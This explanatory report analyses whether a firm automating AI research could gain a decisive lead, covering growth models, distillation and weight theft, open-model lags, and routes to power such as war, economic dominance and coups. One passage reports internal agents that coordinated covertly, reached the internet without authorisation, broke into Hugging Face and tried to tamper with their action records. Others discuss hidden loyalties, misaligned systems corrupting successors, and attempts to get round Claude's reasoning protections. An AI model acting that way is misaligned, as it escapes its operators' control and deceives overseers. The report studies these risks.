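No historical case shows how large a positive λx could be, so Sytsma worked out an upper value from Eth and Davidson's estimates of a software-driven explosion. The calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research:

λx ≈ θ · s · (m − 1) · 1.4

Today's growth rate of 1.4 assumes that software doubles every six months, so its logarithm rises by ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 a year. Automation multiplies the leader's pace by m, which Sytsma sets at 4, so the leader gains (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 4.2 a year on its rival. Only a share s of software progress improves the technology used across the economy, and setting s at one half reduces the gain to 2.1. The share of the speed-up that does not spread to the rival is θ (theta), and setting it at one quarter reduces the gain to about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

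| Share that does not diffuse (θ) | λx per year | Time for a twofold gap to become fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 8 months |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4 months |

Sytsma assumes the value of θ rather than measuring it, although θ matters more than anything else in the formula. If a leader kept half of its speed-up to itself, λx would be twice the largest value in the simulations. If everything diffused, the formula would give zero. It can never give a negative number, so it cannot describe a lead that shrinks.

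Sytsma also misapplies the result by multiplying (m − 1) × 1.4 by the existing gap. That quantity is the difference between two growth rates, so it is the amount by which the logarithmic gap grows each year, whatever the gap's size. It should enter the equation as a fixed yearly addition, like φ.

If the leader starts with a twofold advantage, the two treatments produce very different gaps. Adding 0.5 a year widens the gap to about 24-fold after five years and 300-fold after ten. Using 0.5 as λx widens it to about 4,600-fold after five years and to a 45-digit number after ten. A yearly addition would also end when the rival automated its own research, whereas the model keeps λx constant for 20 years.

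A positive λx can still be justified if both actors have automated their research and r is above 1, because the one with better software then improves faster. For small gaps, the growth equation gives a λx of roughly (λ − β) times the current growth rate. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues used and a 4.5-month doubling time, this is 0.39 × 1.85 ≈ 0.7 a year. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, it is about 0.3. Sytsma's 0.5 lies between these values, but both values assume that both actors have automated research and that there is no diffusion. Both would also rise as progress sped up, reaching about 7 and 3 at ten times today's pace.

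### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

About 20% of the runs converged, and about half ended with a hundredfold gap in income per person. The rest were diverging by the model's mathematical test, but a gap can grow too slowly to matter much, and in these runs the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

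A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap grew. The share of converging runs stayed close to 20% whether the leader started 3 or 24 months ahead. But the longer head start raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly, and from 39% to 58% when it responded slowly.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average, and the fastest took about three, according to Sytsma's plain-language summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Nearly all the others depended on income reinvested in hardware, and their median time was about 14.5 years. Even the fastest runs are slow compared with a software-driven explosion, partly because income depends on deployment and hardware as well as AI quality.

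Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One option, "denial", combines limits on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and construction. Another, "containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Measure begun at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gaps prevented, positive λx | Hundredfold gaps prevented, negative λx |
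|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if it was not. Denial worked better when the follower started it earlier. With a positive λx, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted while the income gap was still small.

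### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws before the simulation began. The frequency of runaway leads in the results partly reflects this range, so it is not the probability that such a lead will happen.

The totals allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of these reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only about 5% did. Someone who thought there was just a 20% chance of a positive λx would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about

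0.2 × 78% + 0.8 × 5% ≈ 20%

of cases, instead of about half. The difference between 78% and 5% is more informative than the overall total, because it shows how much depends on λx within the model.

The intervention results also depend on how strong Sytsma assumed the measures would be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06 a year. If λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing. The measure can change the sign of λx only where λx was already close to zero, which helps explain the 11.5%. A measure that cut the leader's research speed more sharply might do better. The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference from the other group.

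The model also keeps λx constant as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows, because a distant rival has more to gain from copying. Divergence would then end at a very large but finite gap. For example, if λx started at 0.5 and fell by 0.1 for each unit of the logarithmic gap x, it would reach zero when x was 5, and the gap would stop growing at about 150-fold rather than reaching a 45-digit number.

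### A gap that settles

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model in which catch-up limits the gap from the start. Gan, an economist, wrote it to study agreements between rival countries to pause AI development. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In its simplest version, the gap G changes at the rate

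dG/dt = ν − a − δ · G

Here ν (nu) is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the rival's own research, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap widens, the rival learns more from the leader, until the two speeds match. The gap then stays at

G* = (ν − a) / δ

Suppose the leader advances by 0.05 units a month, the rival's own research adds 0.01, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.10 = 0.4 units. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap settles at 0.9. A lasting increase in speed therefore widens the gap only up to a new limit. For the gap to keep growing, the leader has to keep speeding up relative to the rival's own research.

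In Sytsma's figures, sole possession adds 2.1 a year to the logarithmic gap before any diffusion. If diffusion removes 10% of the gap each month, an annual rate of about 1.2, the gap settles at 2.1 ÷ 1.2 = 1.75, which is a nearly sixfold lead. If diffusion removes 15% a year, close to a standard assumption about how fast research knowledge becomes obsolete, it settles at more than a million-fold. Two actors that start equal would be about fivefold apart after two years with the faster diffusion and 38-fold apart with the slower.

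In Gan's model, a leader that stops can also stay ahead for longer than its original lead. In the main example, the rival is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. At first, about 81% of the rival's progress comes from diffusion. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy and the rival has to rely more on its own slower research. A rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and got the 81% by fitting the model to them, not by measuring diffusion.

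A lead measured in months can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. This can happen if both countries pause AI research while their stocks of chips keep growing, because a rival that secretly resumes work later has more chips to close the gap with. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

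When two actors have both automated their research, whether the lead grows depends on whether acceleration has a stronger effect than diffusion. The growth equation gives a coefficient for acceleration of 0.7 a year, or about 0.06 a month. If diffusion closes 10% of the logarithmic gap each month, it has the stronger effect at today's pace, and the lead shrinks. But the effect of acceleration grows in proportion to the pace of progress, and it exceeds the effect of diffusion above about 1.7 times today's pace, or nearly four times with the lower value of λ. Beyond that point, the lead grows even if the rival copies as effectively as before.

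This calculation assumes that diffusion does not speed up along with research. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that faster progress by an AI leader has often helped its competitors catch up. Google invented the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. If rivals have more to copy when the leader makes more discoveries, diffusion could keep a lead from growing even if research becomes much faster.

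## How soon would rivals have the same capability?

A rival can get an idea, a method or a working system through diffusion. A rival that gets only an idea, such as a new way to train models, still has to work out the details. A method includes those details, such as code, training data and knowledge of which experiments failed. A working system can start doing research at once, but the rival may not know how to build a better one.

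### Papers, staff moves and independent discovery

Published research mostly passes on ideas. Anyone can read a paper on the day it appears, but a developer may need weeks of experiments to find out whether the idea helps its own models, and months to train a new model that uses it. The leader can stop publishing, but each product it releases still shows rivals what is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

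Staff who move to a rival cannot lawfully take code, but they remember which ideas worked and which wasted months of compute. A new employer could use that knowledge within weeks, though rebuilding a whole training system would take longer. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, AI companies routinely offer their most sought-after staff pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Long notice periods and giving each employee access to only part of a project would slow this transfer of knowledge. Full automation might slow it further, because AI systems would make most of the discoveries and few people would understand them all.

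Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, even if the leader keeps its work secret. Leading developers know the same older research, use similar chips and hire people with similar training, so several of them are often working on the same problem. How long a rival takes depends on its researchers and how much compute it has.

Secrecy has a poor record against the other channels too. Sytsma notes that Britain's industrial advances spread to other countries despite efforts to prevent it. But that took decades, and a leader in AI might need to keep its secrets for only months.

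### Copying a model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it with someone else's model if it can collect enough answers. The answers show how the stronger model behaves, at least on the kinds of task the rival asked about, but they don't reveal its design or training code. The rival also needs a good model of its own to train.

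In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of unauthorised copying, saying they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

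Anthropic blocks access from China, so the copiers use proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some also buy conversations that resellers saved without the users' knowledge. They particularly want a model's step-by-step reasoning, which companies hide because it makes good training data. One developer sent Claude over 12,000 test requests to look for ways around this protection. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

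OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt to extract hidden reasoning that began in early July 2026. OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of making distillation the core of their development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. DeepSeek was still updating V3 that December,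 so the data may have gone into later versions.

Moonshot says K3 improved mainly because of the company's own changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is good evidence that Chinese developers can make progress of their own, but it does not show that they managed without copying, because answers collected earlier would still have been useful and some later attempts got through. Moonshot's account is compatible with copying, since a company can design its own model and then train it on a competitor's answers.

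If the allegation about K3 is right, copying can be quick. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, judging by the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and K3 followed by about late July. A developer can slow copying by banning suspicious accounts, hiding reasoning or subtly changing the answers it gives to suspected copiers, as the agencies recommend. Withholding the model works better. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public.

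### Open weights and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, rivals get a working system the same day, though not necessarily the training data or the full method. So far, the companies that publish the weights of their best models have mostly been behind the leader, so the open models have been about as good as the leader's were some months earlier. A company that was the only one able to fully automate AI research would have little reason to publish its weights.

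A rival could steal the leader's newest system, and also the method for building it if the theft includes the training code and research notes. Copying the files might take hours or days, though getting into the network could take much longer. A rival that gets only the weights can run the stolen system and use it for research, but the leader will soon have a better one.

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights by the kind of attacker each could stop. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting AI that companies use internally, puts today's leading developers at roughly level 3. At that level, a company can disrupt attacks by criminal groups and insiders,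 but not by attackers with the resources of a state.

Level 5 is the security standard for defending against the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching it could take five years of research and very large investment. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If both estimates are right, the first company to automate its research will do so before it can protect the result from a determined state.

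Outsiders can gain access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched the limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The group could use the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could cut off its access.

### The fast-follower objection

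Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of AI companies' spending on labour and compute, has argued that a follower may be better placed than the leader. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI had a legal or technical way to stop competitors from using its products this way.

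The objection is powerful because the leader is supposed to stay ahead by using better AI to speed up its research. If the leader sells access to that AI, that also speeds up the follower's research. But the follower wouldn't automatically overtake the leader. If OpenAI sold access to GPT-8, for example, OpenAI would also have the model, would have had it first, and would know how it was built. The AI researchers the follower rented would start from an older model and older methods.

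The growth equation used earlier gives a rough idea of who would win. Suppose the follower does all its research with the leader's best model, but can rent only a share s of the research labour that the leader uses itself. If the leader's software is G times as good as the follower's, the follower's percentage growth rate divided by the leader's is

s^λ · G^β

The first factor is the penalty for having less labour. The second is the advantage of being behind, since the follower has easier discoveries left to make. The gap stops changing when the two cancel out, which happens at

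G* = (1/s)^r

With r (the returns to research effort) at 1.39, a follower that can rent as much labour as the leader uses will eventually close the gap. If it can rent half as much, the gap settles at about 2.6-fold; at a tenth, about 25-fold; and at a hundredth, about 600-fold. These gaps would be smaller if the follower also used its own AI, and larger if it had less compute for experiments. If the two developers were isolated from each other, the gap would grow without limit at this value of r, so even limited access to the leader's model makes a big difference.

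The leader can respond by making that access worse. It could keep its best system for itself and sell a weaker one, or sell capable systems that do only narrow jobs. It could also limit how much each customer uses, and might want to anyway if it needs the chips for its own research. If it sold only models that were three months old, at today's pace they would be about 1.6 times worse than its newest, and the gap would settle at about twofold. At ten times today's pace, they would be about 100 times worse, and the gap would settle at about 600-fold. A short release delay therefore protects the leader little now, but would protect it much more once research had sped up.

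A leader that kept its best system internal would lose sales, a point Christiano raises against secretive projects. But a company that expected full automation to be decisive might accept that loss for several months.

The copying campaigns suggest that bans alone would not keep rivals out, but that smuggled access would be a poor substitute for a research workforce. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), its peak of 3 million a day would come to 6 billion tokens. Chan and colleagues counted 500,000 tokens as one AI researcher's working day, so 6 billion would equal a day's work by about 12,000 AI researchers. That is less than 0.1% of the number they think OpenAI's compute could sustain. Such access is much more useful for collecting training data than for running research.

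Theft of the model's weights would undo most of the leader's precautions. A rival that stole them could run as many copies as its own chips allow, and the leader could not ban its accounts or limit its use. Whitfill's argument would then apply in full, and the rival would also not have to pay the leader.

### How far apart developers are now

The best-measured lag is between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. Requiring the open model to have the higher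 score raises the average to six months. An Epoch AI estimate for January 2023 to October 2025, using the same index, was three months.

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, used a different index, produced by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the open models' lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

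| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed model |
|---|---|
| Best open model, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek-R1, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
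| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |

A single release can change estimates of the lag a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at its widest, nearly 10 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at its smallest around the release of R1 a month later. The two analyses use different benchmarks, but DeepSeek's switch to a reasoning model probably explains much of the difference.

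The capability gap changes just as abruptly. The best open model before Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind when it appeared in October, but by 4 December, after new closed releases, it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

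The leading closed developers are much closer to each other. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the index scores for 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, GPT-6 Astra later that month and Gemini 4 Argon in October, so OpenAI matched Fable 5.1's score within about a month and Google within about seven weeks. The December figures for Kimi put the top closed models within about a point of each other.

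So the rival most likely to match the leader first is another closed developer with plenty of compute. The four-month lag of open models is a better guide to when everyone else would get the capability.

### What public models leave out

These comparisons use the dates on which models became public. If the leader waits longer than its rival before releasing a model, the true lag is longer than the public one:

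true lag = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose a rival releases a comparable model two months after the leader does. If the leader uses each new model internally for four months before release and the rival waits only one month, the true lag is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 months. A delay on the rival's side shortens the true lag. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users 12 days before publishing its weights, so measuring from the earlier date would cut Raschka's figure from 64 days to 52.

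Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Anthropic's Mythos models are an example. A company close to full automation would have a stronger incentive to hold a model back, because the model would be worth more to its own research. According to Hyperdimensional's essay, AI research will probably be automated almost entirely out of public view.

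Public benchmarks can also make followers look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers do this more aggressively than closed-model developers. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

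A model's score does not measure everything a company needs to automate its research. The company also needs software to coordinate thousands of agents, records of past experiments and enough chips to run new ones. Closed developers may also have a growing advantage in the feedback they get from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies continuous training on this feedback as the first clear technical area where they could dominate open models.

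### How long sole possession would last

The leader stops being the only actor with full automation once a rival also reaches it, even if the leader has since moved far ahead. If a rival is two months of its own work away, it will get there in two months whether the leader's research has become twice or twenty times as fast. A faster leader will just make more progress in those two months.

| What happens to the system | What ends sole possession | Likely duration |
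|---|---|---|
| The leader publishes the weights | Rivals run it on their own chips | Days |
| The leader sells full access | Rivals rent it, openly or through proxies | Days or weeks |
| The leader uses it only internally and nobody steals it | The closest rival automates its own research | One to six months |
| The leader uses it only internally and a rival steals it | The thief runs the stolen system | Days or weeks after the theft |

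These durations are judgements. The estimate for internal use starts from the one to two months that recently separated the leading closed developers. Undisclosed models could add several months to that gap. The gap could grow further if the leader stopped releasing products, because rivals could no longer learn from them. If a rival two months behind had been getting half of its progress that way, it would need four months to reach the leader's current level. But the rival would probably have automated much of its own research by then, which would shorten that time.

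The leader could remain the only one with the capability for more than six months if it had a large hidden lead, or if its closest rivals depended heavily on copying or were short of chips. Rivals could take a year or more to catch up if full automation needed a discovery that they were not already close to making. Companies have regularly matched each other's public models, which is evidence against such a long delay, but they did so when they could all study one another's products.

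The timing of a theft is harder to predict, because it depends on when a capable state decides to try and whether it already has access. A state that had broken in beforehand could copy the system soon after the leader finished it, so the leader might have sole possession for only days. With security at about level 3, the leader could not rule this out. The theft would give the system to that state and any developers it chose to supply, but not to the other American companies.

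## Could the lead be turned into power over others, and who could prevent it?

Even a hundredfold lead in software doesn't give a developer soldiers, factories or the right to give orders. To dominate others, the developer would have to use its AI to build weapons, outgrow every other economy or take control of a government. Other people could delay or resist all three.

Delay matters because the lead may be short. Even if the leader kept its AI secret, its closest rival might automate AI research within one to six months. The leader could stay ahead for some time after that, but the gap would shrink as the leader's software approached its limits. The leader would have to gain power before then, or something else that rivals could not take back by catching up.

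The times in this table are rough judgements for a world in which AI is far better than today's but factories, armies and government offices start out much as they are now.

| Route | Steps that must follow | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find flaws, break into networks, strike at the right moment | Days to months |
| Military superiority | Design, test, build and deploy weapons, and neutralise nuclear forces | Several years, or less with very advanced robotics |
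| Economic dominance | Pass half of world output, stop others from copying, build factories | Several years to decades |
| Seizure of a state | Put loyal AI into the armed forces and government, then get people to obey | Months or years to prepare, days to carry out |

### Military and cyber advantage

Amadori and colleagues list the weapons that believers expect advanced AI to produce, including drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, defences against nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

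The leader would probably use cyberattacks first, because most of the work is digital. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a field where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also expect that attackers and defenders in such fields could both work at the speed of AI, but a rival without comparable AI would find and repair flaws more slowly than the leader exploited them. Even so, cutting off a country's electricity would not be enough to govern it. The victim could repair its systems, and its armed forces might still be able to respond.

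Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning the lead into power over others. But Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, claims that the leader's advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests that better sensors could greatly improve missile defence and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Such a defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival can launch 200 warheads, and the defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. On average two get through, and the chance that at least one does is

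1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

To reduce that chance to 10%, the defence would have to stop 99.95% of the warheads. The leader could also try to destroy them before launch. If it destroyed 90%, 20 would remain, and the chance that at least one got through would fall to 18%. But it would first have to find submarines and mobile launchers, and it could never rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy.

Aschenbrenner expects older militaries to become outclassed "within a matter of years", which is longer than the leader is likely to be the only one with the technology. In that time, a rival that saw the leader deploying interceptors could build more warheads, put its missiles on higher alert or attack first. Nuclear deterrence would therefore probably survive the first months of a lead, but it might not survive several years in which only the leader's weapons kept improving.

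The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use the bomb to dominate the Soviet Union. It had only a handful of bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to start another war. The leading AI actor could likewise have too few weapons and too little willingness to use them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots did all the work, a country could turn extra output into extra workers, and a larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one.

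Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k · Y0 · t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so it rises as the economy grows. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and is growing at 10% a year, while all other countries trade with each other as a single bloc. The bloc has 40% of output, so it grows at 6.7%. After five years, the leader's share is 67%. After nine years it is 86%, and just before the end of the tenth year it passes 99%. By then the leader's economy is almost 200 times its original size and the bloc's has tripled. If the leader starts at 30% a year, the whole process takes a little over three years.

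The leader wins in this model only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of 73%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

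But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes its chip-making machines, for example. Davidson thinks a country might accept such a loss for a while, or withdraw from trade gradually, if it expected to dominate soon afterwards.

He finds diffusion a more convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI could teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots and much of the knowledge would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its companies and citizens richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated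 effort to stop the spread of technology. A bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states seems most likely to make that effort.

For a single company the difficulty is mostly physical. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and has somehow acquired $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company has nine months before a competitor catches up, its capital must double every month:

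$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

He had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would need eight to nine years, and after nine months it would have only about $1.7 trillion. In a later edit, he wrote that he should have considered the more capable AI available after a software-driven intelligence explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible. He still calls the company's success possible but unlikely.

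An economic lead would normally end when the leader ran out of technology to discover and others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after its rivals had equally good technology. But the country would first need an enormous space industry, and others might fight to keep it from claiming everything.

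### Seizing a state from within

A small group could take over a state that already has an army and a large economy instead of building its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse orders, and engineers can resign. If AI systems do those jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.

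Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion, and use it to plot to seize power.

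The plotters would still have to wait for the armed forces and ministries to install the AI, which normally takes years of purchasing and testing. A government that feared falling behind a foreign rival might move faster. The takeover itself could be quick, since past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. After that, the plotters would need the police, courts, banks and regional governments to comply, though Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions reduces the human support needed to seize or consolidate power.

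Unlike the other routes, a coup requires a lead over the plotters' fellow citizens, courts and soldiers, who may have access only to public models. Plotters could have this lead even if a foreign rival's AI were just as good. For example, a company that uses its best model internally for four months before releasing it might threaten its own country while level with its foreign rivals. A plotter who is already head of state might not need a lead at all, because control of the government's AI might be enough.

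To reduce this danger, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several groups inside and outside a company have access to its most capable AI, and that armed forces avoid relying on a single supplier. They also recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties. These measures partly conflict with the secrecy that protects a lead from foreign theft, because each additional group with access could leak.

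### Would a large enough gap remove the delay?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence would remove all such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), writing that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

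That record is good evidence about hospitals and airlines, which obey regulators and can wait. It is weaker evidence about a government that expects to lose a war, and weaker still about people planning a coup, who would ignore rules that slow everyone else down.

Physical delays also slow actors who break the law. Suppose a new weapon normally takes two years to research and design, and three more to build factories, test it and train crews. If AI did the research and design instantly, the weapon would still take three years. To finish within six months, the leader would also have to do the physical work six times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that even AI that surpassed people in every field might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

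Believers can answer that a much more intelligent planner would look for a shorter route. It might choose a weapon that existing factories can make, simulate most of the tests or take over equipment others have built. This answer is most persuasive for cyberattacks and coups, which use existing computers, armies and institutions, and least persuasive for missile defence and economic growth, which need huge amounts of new equipment.

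A wider gap in AI quality can therefore shorten every route, but some more than others. The leader also doesn't have to finish before rivals fully automate AI research. It has longer to build if its lead keeps growing after that, but if software soon reaches its limits, rivals will have caught up before most of the factories are ready.

### An actor that cannot control its AI

All these routes work only if the AI does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, winning the race gives the owner no power over anyone. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine differ mainly on whether the AI will do what its owner wants.

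OpenAI has already had a small failure of this kind. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which the company gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents showed several of the abilities that a seizure of power would require, though the incident was far from one.

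Automated research could make such failures harder to notice, because people would see less of the work and might lose the expertise to judge it. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could also corrupt the training of its successors. A leader in a close race would have little time to look for such a problem.

To seize a state, plotters would have to give their AI access to weapons, communications and government systems, and remove the people who could switch it off. If the AI then disobeyed them, it would already have most of what it needed to take power itself.

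The risk that the leader loses control of its AI is a strong reason for nobody to want to win the race this way. That risk doesn't protect everyone else, who could lose their independence to the AI instead of to its owner. It might slow a cautious leader, though, since an owner who doubts that its AI will obey has a reason to keep it away from weapons.

### A company under a government

The first actor to automate AI research may well be an American company. In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a growing gap between a company's internal models and public ones could give the company great economic power, or large advantages in hacking and persuasion. They call the risk speculative but point out that companies have abused similar advantages before. In the 17th century, the Dutch East India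 Company gained a world monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. In the 1950s, the United Fruit Company used lobbying and public relations to help cause a coup in Guatemala.

Both companies depended on a state. The Dutch government had given the East India Company the right to wage war, and the CIA organised the Guatemalan coup. An AI company has no army, and its data centres need land, electricity and chips that governments can cut off.

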